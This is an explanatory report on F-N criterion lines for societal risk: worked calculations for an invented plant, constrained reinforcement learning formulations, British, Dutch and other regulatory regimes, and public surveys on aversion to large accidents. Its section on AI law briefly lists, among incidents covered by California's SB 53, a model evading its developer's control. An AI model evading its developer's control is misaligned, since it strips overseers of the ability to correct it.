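# Societal F-N criterion lines as constraints on learned policies

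## F-N curves, criterion lines and constrained policies

An F-N curve plots the number of deaths, n, on the horizontal axis and F(n), the yearly frequency with which an activity causes accidents that kill n or more people, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic because the values run from one death to thousands, and from an accident every few years to one in a million years. Risk analysts draw these curves for chemical plants, dams and flood defences. Regulators in several countries add a criterion line, a limit that the curve should not exceed at any n. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists F-N diagrams among the quantitative ways to show a risk threshold.

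Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers who want the system to be safe also limit the harm it may cause, usually by setting a single maximum for the average harm. A criterion line instead limits the whole F-N curve.

### Three accidents and their curve

Analysts distinguish the risk to one person from the risk to society. TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car whose technical failures cause a death with probability 10⁻⁵ a year. An owner may well accept that risk, because it is in the same range as the average death rate in traffic. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the expected number of deaths is about 0.01 a year. If it sells 10 million, the expected number is about 100, and society may object although no owner's risk has changed. An F-N curve adds information about how many people die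 at a time, which a yearly total leaves out.

An imaginary chemical plant has three possible accidents. A small leak kills 1 person and has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻³ a year (once in 200 years). A fire kills 10 people, at 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 2,000 years). A toxic cloud kills 200 people, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 50,000 years). All the figures for the plant below are simple arithmetic, not published results.

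Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, define F(n) as the sum of the frequencies of all accidents with n or more deaths. It is easiest to start from the largest accident and work down:

- F(200) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the toxic cloud alone
- F(10) = 5 × 10⁻⁴ + 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year
- F(1) = 5 × 10⁻³ + 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 5.52 × 10⁻³ a year

The curve falls in steps. It is level from 2 to 10 deaths because no accident at this plant kills 2 to 9 people, and from 11 to 200 deaths because none kills 11 to 199.

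The expected fatalities, which risk engineers also call potential loss of life, are the average number of deaths a year. Each accident contributes its frequency times its deaths. The leak contributes 0.005, the fire 0.005 and the toxic cloud 0.004, which makes 0.014 a year, or one death every 71 years on average. This is also the area under the F-N curve, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* notes for a similar example with two accidents. For the plant, the area is 0.00552 for n = 1, then nine steps of 0.00052 for n from 2 to 10, then 190 steps of 0.00002 for n from 11 to 200, which also add up to 0.014. Logarithmic axes make that area hard to judge by eye. The toxic cloud accounts for fewer than 4 in every 1,000 accidents at this plant but nearly three in ten of the expected deaths.

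TU Delft plots yearly probabilities, while Evans and Høj use yearly frequencies. For events this rare the difference is negligible. A frequency of 0.00552 a year corresponds to a probability of about 0.00550 that at least one accident happens in a given year.

### The criterion line and its slope

A straight criterion line on logarithmic axes has the formula C(n) = L/n^α, where L is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths and −α is the slope of the line. A system passes if F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n.

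With L = 0.01 and α = 1, the criterion line is C(n) = 0.01/n. The line falls along each flat stretch of the plant's F-N curve, so the curve is closest to the line, or furthest above it, at the right-hand end of the stretch. The plant therefore needs checking only at 1, 10 and 200 deaths. The table also gives a line with slope −2 and the same L.

| Deaths n | F(n) per year | 0.01/n | F(n) as a multiple of 0.01/n | 0.01/n² | F(n) as a multiple of 0.01/n² |
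|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.52 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² | 0.55 | 1 × 10⁻² | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.52 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 80 |

The plant passes the line with slope −1 everywhere and fails the line with slope −2 at 10 and at 200 deaths. Evans and Høj measure how intolerable a system is by v, the largest ratio of the system's F-N curve to the criterion line. A system is exactly tolerable when v = 1. The plant has v = 0.55 against the first line and v = 80 against the second. To pass the second line, its toxic cloud would have to become 80 times rarer, occurring once in 4 million years.

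Under a slope of −1, the permitted frequency of accidents with N or more deaths falls tenfold when N increases tenfold, and under a slope of −2 it falls a hundredfold. TU Delft uses the common labels "risk neutral" for a slope of −1 and "risk averse" for −2, and says the steeper line is motivated by public aversion to large accidents. Such aversion means judging one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each, although the total is the same. The consultant N. P. Høj writes in his slides that the slope may "supposedly" model this aversion, and that whether the aversion is rational remains open to discussion.

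How strict a line is depends on its slope and its anchor point, the pair of frequency and death count through which the line passes. If two lines share an anchor, the steeper one is stricter above the anchor and looser below it. The two lines in the table share an anchor at one death, so the steeper line is stricter at every larger n. If the anchor moves to 100 deaths at 10⁻⁴ a year, the line with slope −1 is still 0.01/n, but the line with slope −2 becomes 1/n². That line now permits one fatal accident a year, and the plant passes it with v = 0.8.

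Many regimes draw two criterion lines. Risk is unacceptable above the upper line and acceptable below the lower one. Between the lines, the operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking the remaining measures that are practicable and cost-effective. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department applies guidelines of this form, with an additional vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

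### Policies, occupancy measures and budgets

An analyst estimates a plant's accident frequencies and then compares them with a criterion line. A learned system complicates this, because the frequencies depend on what the system does. The standard mathematical model for such a system is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high total reward, often without knowledge of P.

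The constrained version adds a cost function c(s, a), for example the expected number of deaths from taking action a in state s. In the form that *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as standard, the policy must

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over random outcomes, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards and costs less weight, and b is the expected-cost budget. Accident frequencies are rates per year, so a version that limits the long-run average cost to b, without discounting, suits them better. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses that version and allows several cost functions, each with its own upper bound.

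The long-run version rests on the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. Once they are known, the average cost is a weighted sum:

average cost = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), over all pairs of state and action.

The average reward has the same form, with r in place of c. Both are linear in μ, so doubling the time in a risky pair doubles that pair's contribution to the cost. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives this for stationary policies, whose rule does not change with time. Under a policy that keeps changing, the share of time spent in each pair may never converge.

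Suppose that a learned controller runs a plant and chooses between fast and slow production. Day and night each take half of the time. Fast production earns 3 units of reward and slow production earns 1. Slow production causes no deaths. Fast production causes expected deaths at a rate of 0.04 a year by day, when many people are near, and 0.008 a year by night. These figures are also invented. A controller that always runs fast earns 3 units of reward and causes 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.024 expected deaths a year.

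Suppose the budget is 0.014, the expected fatalities of the three-accident plant. Running fast adds 2 units of reward by day or by night, but causes a fifth as many expected fatalities at night, so the best policy runs fast at night first. Doing so all night uses 0.004 of the budget. The remaining 0.010 allows fast production by day for a quarter of the total time, since 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.010. For the last quarter, also by day, the plant runs slowly. The average reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

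That calculation is a small linear program, in which the goal and the limits are both weighted sums of the unknowns, here the shares of time. In larger problems an action also changes which state comes next, and further linear equations relate the shares to the transition probabilities. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the discounted form of the program and shows how to recover the policy by dividing the share of each action in a state by the total share of that state. For the controller, fast production by day has a share of 0.25 out of 0.5, so the policy is to choose it half of the time, at random. The solution also gives a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, which is the reward lost by tightening the limit by one unit. Here it is 2/0.04 = 50 units of reward per expected death a year.

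This program uses only the average number of deaths, so it does not distinguish deaths that occur one at a time from 200 deaths at once. Lu and Yi (2026) make the general point in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that expected-cost limits do not directly control the probability of rare, high-cost events such as overloads or failures.

### Limits on the bad years

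Two other kinds of limit constrain more than the average cost. One is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost of an episode or a year exceeds a threshold. If D is the total, d the threshold and δ the permitted probability, the constraint is P(D > d) ≤ δ. Lu and Yi write it for the discounted cost of a whole trajectory and allow several such constraints, each with its own cost function, threshold and probability.

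A chance constraint on the three-accident plant could require that no more than 1 year in 1,000 brings more than 9 deaths. Only years with a fire or a toxic cloud matter here, since ten leaks in one year are so unlikely that they can be ignored. The probability of such a year is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,900, so the plant meets the constraint. This probability matches F(10) because the plant almost never has two accidents in one year. At an operation with frequent accidents, the two would differ. A year with ten accidents that each kill one person counts toward the constraint's limit just as a year with one fire does, but those accidents don't add to F(10).

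Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a given worst fraction of outcomes. For the same plant, the worst 1 in 1,000 of a million years of operation is 1,000 years. About 20 of those years have a toxic cloud, with 4,000 deaths in all. About 500 have a fire, with 5,000 deaths. The other 480 have a small leak, with 480 deaths. The average is 9,480/1,000, so the CVaR is about 9.5 deaths, and the plant would meet a CVaR limit of 10.

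The two constraints respond differently when the worst accident becomes deadlier. Suppose the toxic cloud kills 2,000 people instead of 200, at the same frequency. The probability of a year with more than 9 deaths does not change, so the plant still meets its chance constraint. The CVaR rises to about 45, far above the limit of 10. The plant also violates the criterion line 0.01/n, which permits accidents with 2,000 or more deaths only 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, a quarter of the cloud's frequency.

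In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the choice between CVaR and a quantile depends on the purpose. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how large the losses are when things go wrong, which CVaR measures. A company that builds self-driving cars needs to guarantee a probability of accidents, so the paper limits a quantile, the level that the total cost stays under with a given probability. This limit is equivalent to a chance constraint. It suits the car maker only if the number of accidents is all that matters. If the maker also cares how many people die in each accident, as a criterion line implies, it needs more than one threshold.

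### From a curve to a policy

A criterion line limits, for every n, the yearly frequency of single accidents that kill n or more people. A constrained Markov decision process has a finite number of limits on averages, which the policy meets through the time it spends in each state and action. Chance constraints and CVaR respond to the tail, but they measure total harm over a year or an episode rather than harm per accident. Lu and Yi add that a chance constraint is generally not linear in the occupancy measure, so the linear program above no longer applies directly.

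*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) is a precedent for limiting more than one number at a time. It limits how far a quantity falls short, on average, of each level in a range. Each average shortfall is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem remains a linear program, although an infinite one. A criterion line instead limits how often accidents of each size occur. Anyone applying one to a learned system therefore has to decide which sizes to limit, whether to count single accidents or yearly totals, and how to attach an accident frequency to each state and action.

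## How regulators have drawn and used criterion lines

Britain and the Netherlands both drew criterion lines for chemical plants near housing, but with different slopes. Neither country made its line a hard limit, and both have since moved away from the original form.

### Britain's anchor point

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published its best-known criterion for large accidents in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion is a single point. HSE gave no slope for a line through it, and referred readers to a separate discussion of ways to extrapolate to other numbers of deaths.

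The anchor point comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to a resident population. Parliament discussed reports on the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE took that judgement as a measure of what society would accept, and an official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. The anchor point is therefore a political decision about one place. The decision concerned existing installations, which may have made it more lenient than a decision about new ones. HSE notes that refusing permission for new housing near a plant costs little compared with forcing changes on existing developments, and it uses different criteria for planning advice.

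HSE restricted the criterion point to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that the criterion may not be valid for a burst dam or for crushing in a stadium crowd. It also warned that its numerical criteria are guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks".

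A frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A line with slope −1 through that point has L = 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01, which gives C(n) = 0.01/n, the line that the three-accident plant passed with v = 0.55. A line with slope −2 through the same point is 0.5/n². The plant passes that line at 1 and at 10 deaths but fails it at 200, where its toxic cloud is 1.6 times as frequent as the line allows. Whether the plant passes therefore depends on the slope, which HSE's point does not determine. These calculations use HSE's figures, but HSE did not publish them.

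HSE later checked real sites against the criterion point. The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999 required operators of the most hazardous sites to report how likely major accidents were, how far their effects might reach and how many people they could affect. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around every site under the regulations. In *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, O'Donnell (2009) reported for HSE that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion.

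That count is evidence that a regulator can apply such a criterion to a whole industry, and that the criterion picks out a minority of sites. However, the count is based on modelled risk. HSE has to assume that each site holds the full quantity of dangerous substances its planning consent allows, so an estimate may exceed the risk a site usually creates. O'Donnell also describes the criterion in terms of an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, whereas the 2001 criterion refers to deaths.

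### From a line to a single total

HSE also issued a circular telling its inspectors how to judge the safety reports that operators submit: SPC/Permissioning/37, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). *Risk tolerability targets*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), dates the circular to 2012.

HSE assumed in the circular that the 2001 point lies on a line with slope −1. A footnote supports that slope by citing past incidents, which show how often accidents of each size have happened but are not evidence about aversion to large accidents.

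HSE then converted the line into two single-number measures. Potential loss of life is the expected number of fatalities, while the risk integral also adds up all accidents but gives larger ones extra weight. The boundary of the worst band became a risk integral of about 500,000 or a potential loss of life of 75,000. HSE gave no unit, but the second figure fits deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. The lower boundary, which HSE assumed to be a hundred times lower, became 2,000 and 520. Those figures are 250 and 144 times lower, probably because a total along a line also depends on the largest accident it includes.

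HSE started with a limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people. It later told inspectors to base their judgements on potential loss of life, the expected number of deaths per year, because research had questioned the use of explicit scale aversion. Under this measure, an accident that kills 75 people every 1,000 years counts the same as one death about every 13 years.

This choice fits poorly with HSE's own comparison of the available measures. O'Donnell's table lists F-N curves as the generally accepted way to present societal risk, with no significant disadvantages, and the expected number of deaths as easy to understand but less informative. But the single totals were practical, because operators were reluctant to pay for full quantitative risk assessments. HSE therefore wrote a rough method that uses a site's largest possible accident and its frequency, and a more refined one for common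 substances such as chlorine. It cautioned inspectors that the inputs to both methods were so uncertain that the results showed a level of risk and not an absolute value.

HSE asked operators to make low-cost or reasonable-cost improvements voluntarily and expected larger reductions when old plant reached the end of its life, but it did not enforce reductions on the basis of societal risk alone. Where the risk to one person was intolerable, the operator had to reduce it almost regardless of cost. Stanley and colleagues note that HSE called the worst band of societal risk "intolerable" in 2001 but "uncomfortably high" in the circular. They think the policy of not enforcing is the likely reason, and add that industry treats the two terms as the same in practice.

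HSE still expected a more detailed analysis and required more spending on safety the closer a site came to the upper boundary. An operator could reject a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. In the middle band, HSE assumed that an operator should spend at least as much as the benefit was worth, and it mentioned a suggested maximum of ten times as much. It said it was still unclear how this multiple should rise between one and ten.

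In constrained optimisation terms, this resembles a penalty weight on risk that increases with the risk. A Lagrange multiplier is also a penalty weight, but the solver raises it as far as necessary until the policy meets the constraint. Using HSE's line as a hard limit in a constrained Markov decision process would be stricter than HSE was. The solver would give up any amount of reward to bring a policy from just above the line to just below it, and HSE did not demand this of any site on the basis of societal risk alone.

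HSE has since withdrawn the circular. HSE's *Semi permanent circulars*, an index of its guidance for inspectors, lists the circular as now in The National Archives, together with a companion circular on ALARP policy. When HSE wrote the circular, the only societal-risk criterion it recognised for Britain was the 2001 point.

Some regulators still use single-number measures of societal risk. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) consulted in March 2026 on changes to its planning guidance. According to its *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP March 2026* (2026), HSA will in certain circumstances take into account published methods such as the 1999 "scaled risk integral" from Britain's HSE.

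### British planning and company targets

HSE also tried to bring societal risk into decisions about building near hazardous sites. Its existing planning advice was based on the risk to one hypothetical person. It considered how many people a new development would bring, but not how many already lived nearby, so a series of modest housing schemes could together put a large population at risk without HSE advising against any of them on that ground.

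The government received 94 responses to its 2007 consultation, according to the summary of responses to HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*. Of the 76 respondents who answered the question, 97% thought that societal risk should play a part in controlling major hazard sites, and 96% of the 77 who answered on planning decisions thought it should play a part there too. Respondents agreed much less on the method. They questioned whether the calculations were precise enough for individual sites, and whether they should count people on the site or include scale aversion.

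Some industry respondents objected that a plant's societal risk rises when other people build homes around it, so an operator could move above a criterion line without changing anything on the site. The consultation asked whether the parties should share the cost of extra safety measures in such cases. Of 68 respondents, 60% said yes, but most of their comments were about who should pay, and most thought it should be whoever had caused the increase in risk.

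HSE then ran trials with three local planning authorities and seven hazardous sites. One option was a chart with three parallel criterion lines that divided risk into four bands, with no explicit scale aversion. Another was a map of expected deaths on a grid of 100-metre squares, where more than 0.01 expected deaths a year in a square would make further development inadvisable. HSE planned to introduce the new system in 2010/11. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in planning decisions, although in their experience it played a part in some cases, such as schools and hospitals.

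Companies also set their own targets, and Stanley and colleagues show how to turn a limit for a whole site into one for a single accident scenario. For an existing site, they start from the upper line, which allows accidents that kill one or more people at a frequency of 10⁻² a year. They move down by a factor of ten to the middle of the tolerable band, then divide by ten because a site might have ten scenarios of similar size. The result is 10⁻⁴ a year for a scenario that kills one person and 10⁻⁵ for one that kills ten. For a new site, they start from the lower line, and the targets are ten times smaller. They call the division by ten a very generic rule of thumb.

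A solver that controls a whole site would not need this rule, because it could divide the site's allowance among the scenarios in whatever way loses the least reward. Without a common method, companies have set very different targets. Stanley and colleagues report that targets at similar sites with similar hazards are sometimes orders of magnitude apart, often with little justification. They also describe analysts who divide an individual-risk limit by the number of people in a group, which is wrong because the limit for one person does not depend on how many others are exposed.

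### The Dutch line

The Netherlands chose a slope of −2. TU Delft gives the line as C(n) = 10⁻³/n². Dutch "group risk" concerns accidents that kill ten or more people, so in practice the line starts at 10 deaths. The maximum frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more, and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more.

At 10 deaths, the line with slope −1 through HSE's point allows 100 times the frequency that the Dutch line does. The ratio is 1,000 at 100 deaths and 10,000 at 1,000 deaths. HSE's line marks the worst band of risk, while the Dutch line is a reference value for people living near a site. These different roles could explain a constant gap, but the gap grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in deaths, solely because the slopes differ.

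Accident experience cannot settle which slope is better. If 1,000 sites all sat exactly on the Dutch line, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would occur about once in a million years, compared with about once a century if they all sat on the British line. Several decades without such an accident would be unsurprising in either case. Even a regulator who knew the exact frequencies could not infer from them which frequency society ought to accept.

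The Dutch technical advisory committee on flood defences, known as TAW, proposed a rule from which a slope of −2 follows. The committee limits the deaths that an activity causes nationwide by

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is the standard deviation. The risk aversion index k has a proposed value of 3. The policy factor β is larger for voluntary activities than for imposed ones.

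Suppose that an activity takes place at M independent sites and that each has a probability p a year of one accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is then about n√(Mp). If the expected number is small enough to ignore, the rule becomes k·n·√(Mp) ≤ 100β, and therefore

p ≤ (100β / (k√M))² / n².

TU Delft gives the constant in this formula but omits the intermediate algebra, which is simple. The formula contains n², and the line has a slope of −2, because the rule measures aversion by limiting a standard deviation. Changing k to another positive value only moves the line up or down.

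TU Delft notes that the formula reproduces the Dutch industrial line when β = 0.03, M = 1,000 and k = 3. This match gives the formula only limited support, because the same chapter proposes β = 0.01 for factories and filling stations for liquefied petroleum gas, which would make the line nine times stricter. The authorities could have used this reasoning to set their line, but the match does not show that the reasoning is right.

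### Its legal force and its replacement

Dutch law set a legal limit of one in a million a year on the risk of death at a given location. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, 2020) explains that the line for group risk was only an "orientation value", and municipalities had some freedom in applying it. An authority that allowed a site to exceed the line had to justify the decision. According to TU Delft, it also had to justify accepting the risk when the site was below the line.

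The Environment and Planning Act (Omgevingswet) changed this system when it took effect in January 2024. The platform, a national network of external-safety specialists, described the reasons in advance. An evaluation had concluded that the terms and the F-N curve did not fit well with how officials and residents saw risk. Authorities also used the calculation mainly to test spatial plans, so they discussed safety measures too late or too little. The government changed the method because people found it hard to use, and the record contains no finding that the slope of −2 was too strict.

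The new law uses "attention areas", zones around hazardous activities where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. For a fire, the zone extends to where the heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre. For a toxic cloud, planners apply a maximum of 1.5 kilometres. Frequency still plays a small part because the boundary depends on the incident with the longest lethal reach among those more frequent than once in a billion years. Officials were still discussing whether to change that threshold to once in 100 million years. An attention area shows where people could die, but not how often accidents of each size might happen.

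Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the Dutch fire service, explains that the law no longer prescribes the F-N curve but still requires authorities to consider the yearly probability that an accident kills ten or more people. Authorities can use the attention areas for this, ask the applicant for a group-risk calculation or do the calculation themselves. They need not consider group risk at all inside specially designated risk areas. Both Dutch descriptions date from before the law took effect, and Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026) is a draft decree with further safety rules, so some details may have changed.

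### Hong Kong, shipping and dams

The criterion lines for Hong Kong's hazardous installations, for shipping and for dams differ in their anchors and in their cut-offs, which can be frequencies or numbers of deaths. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, includes F-N criteria in its guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment, a method for judging proposed safety rules. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams, a professional body, published criteria for dams in 2003. The table gives the upper line for each.

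| Regime | Slope | Anchor | Cut-off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | −1 | 1 death at 10⁻³ a year | Vertical, at 1,000 deaths | Government guideline for planning and environmental assessment |
| International shipping | −1 | No fixed point; calculated for each ship type from its economic value | None | Guidance for rule-makers, not a limit on individual ships |
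| Australia, existing dams (2003) | −1 up to 100 deaths, then level | 1 death at 10⁻³ a year | Horizontal, at 10⁻⁵ a year | Professional guideline |

The Hong Kong and Australian lines both have a slope of −1, but they treat the largest accidents differently. The Hong Kong guidelines reject a risk of more than 1,000 deaths even at frequencies that the sloping line would allow. The Australian line for dams stops falling at 100 deaths, so a dam that could kill 10,000 people has the same frequency limit as one that could kill 100. The usual argument for this floor is that engineers cannot credibly show that a dam will fail less often. Calling these lines "risk neutral" because of their slope ignores the cutoff and the floor, which matter most for catastrophes.

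A line's anchor point also affects how strict it is. For any number of deaths up to 1,000, the Hong Kong line allows a tenth of the frequency allowed by a line of the same slope through HSE's point. The shipping criteria vary with the economic value of the activity, so a more valuable type of shipping can cause more deaths before its risk counts as intolerable.

### Death counts in AI law

Two American AI statutes define catastrophe partly by a number of casualties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only listed kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or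 a model evading its developer's control.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 comes from the bill as first passed.

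Neither text gives a frequency limit, so on an F-N diagram each definition would be a vertical line at one number of deaths. California refers instead to a "material" risk, and the New York bill prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. Two developers could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to 60 deaths and still disagree about whether the risk is material. The definitions also treat 60 deaths and 60,000 deaths alike, whereas a criterion line would set a much lower frequency limit for the larger accident.

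The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closer to a criterion line. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, and they may present the result as a matrix of the two, but they set their own criteria for which risks to accept. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tied safeguards to the capabilities a model had reached and set no permitted frequency for harm of that size.

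None of these four texts contains a limit on frequency that falls as the number of deaths rises, though other AI standards or company policies may. Adding a frequency to California's definition would make it an anchor point, and its threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident is almost the same as HSE's. But HSE took its frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year from a decision about the industrial installations on Canvey Island, and doubted that it was valid even for dams and sports crowds.

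## Surveys on whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Regulators who choose a slope steeper than −1 usually say that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones with the same total deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace the idea to nuclear engineers in the 1970s. The engineers noticed that society tolerated everyday hazards but worried about possible catastrophes, and they inferred that it was averse to large accidents. Economists and psychologists have since asked people directly, and most of those asked did not think the large accident was worse.

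A common form of the claim is that an accident with n deaths is as bad as n^α accidents with one death each. With α = 1, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 100 single-death accidents. With α = 2, which is how people usually interpret a slope of −2, it is as bad as 10,000 single-death accidents. With α below 1, it is less bad than 100 single-death accidents.

### British surveys of rail passengers

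In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station on the London Underground killed 31 people. London Underground then paid for research on how much to spend on preventing large accidents. *Scale and context effects in the valuation of transport safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the original study. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) summarises it and recalculates one of its results.

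In early 1994 the researchers held 30 focus groups with people who used the Underground and also travelled by car. They asked whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 people who answered, 67% disagreed and 20% agreed. The researchers then offered a choice between two safety schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. The small-accident scheme was chosen by 46% and the large-accident scheme by 23%, while 31% thought them equally good.

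People who preferred one scheme then adjusted the number of deaths prevented in small accidents until the two schemes seemed equally good. This gave the value each person placed on preventing a death in a large accident relative to one in a small accident. The average ratio was 0.98, so people valued the two almost equally.

The researchers later decided that averaging such ratios is misleading. If half of a group values safety in situation A at twice its value in B, and the other half does the opposite, the average ratio is 1.25 in both directions, so each situation seems more valuable than the other. The newer method gives each person's preferred situation a score of 1 and the other a fraction, then divides the average score for one situation by the average score for the other. For the Underground, this lowers the ratio from 0.98 to 0.79.

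Some people explained their answers by saying they doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, whose causes are unusual and hard to predict. The ratio of 0.79 may therefore understate how bad they thought a large accident would be, even though the question fixed the number of deaths each scheme would prevent.

Two more surveys followed in 2006 for the rail industry. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) reported on both in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*. Interviewers questioned 1,033 people at home, and 1,957 people answered over the internet. Respondents chose between programmes that would each prevent ten deaths from different causes. They valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing a single death of a blameless adult passenger in a train accident. For a death in a large tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11.

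The table converts these ratios into exponents. If an accident with n deaths is as bad as n^α single deaths, each of its deaths counts n^(α−1) times as much as a single death, so α = 1 + ln(ratio)/ln(n). The last two columns are calculations made for this report, not published results. They assume that small accidents kill one person, that the large Underground accident kills 27.5 people (the midpoint of the range), and that the large accidents in the 2006 surveys kill ten.

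| Survey | Ratio people gave | Implied α | Ratio if α were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground 1994, original average | 0.98 | 0.99 | 27.5 |
| Underground 1994, newer method | 0.79 | 0.93 | 27.5 |
| Rail 2006, tunnel fire | 1.11 | 1.05 | 10 |
| Rail 2006, collision | 1.18 | 1.07 | 10 |

The exponents are close to 1 and far from 2. The small premium in 2006 may reflect the cause of the accident as well as its size, because the collision resulted from a signal failure. Blame affected respondents' answers much more than size did. They valued preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform at only 0.33.

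Jones-Lee and Spackman distrust internet surveys on safety. In a 2007 internet survey about injuries, 240 of 1,098 people rated an injury with recovery in 4 to 7 days as worse than one with a night in hospital and recovery in 10 to 14 days. However, the home interviews and the internet survey in 2006 gave very similar results.

These findings contradicted the rail industry's earlier practice. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £715,330 where passengers had substantial control over the risk, such as on platforms. It used £2 million where the risk was already high or affected many people who had little or no control over it. The higher figure was based on the judgement of experienced decision makers. The industry switched to a single value in 2003. HSE later did the same for chemical sites when it dropped explicit scale aversion.

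### Choices between risks to groups

Other researchers asked people to act as public officials choosing between risks to a group. In Rheinberger (2010), *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, members of the public and hazard experts did two tasks that involved 1 to 100 possible deaths. Neither group treated one large accident as worse than many small ones.

In one task, participants stated the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad. The researcher used each answer in the next question to build a scale on which each step was equally bad. In the other task, a choice experiment about road safety, participants chose between options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. The estimated exponent was 0.84, which makes an accident with ten deaths about as bad as seven accidents with one death each. The road scenarios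 involved only one to six deaths a year, so the estimate is weak evidence about accidents that kill hundreds.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. When two risks have the same expected number of deaths, they call a preference for the one with the more spread-out range of possible death tolls "catastrophe acceptance". Thirteen results show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

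The three results that show aversion are weak evidence for a steep line:

- Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether one person should die for certain, or whether 100 people should each face a 1 in 100 risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the gamble.
- Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators. These officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.
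- Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion in choices about nuclear power. Their respondents concentrated on the number of deaths in an accident and neglected its probability, which differs from weighing the two with an exponent above 1.

In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues (2012), the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each rather than large accidents. About 40% of officials agreed, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

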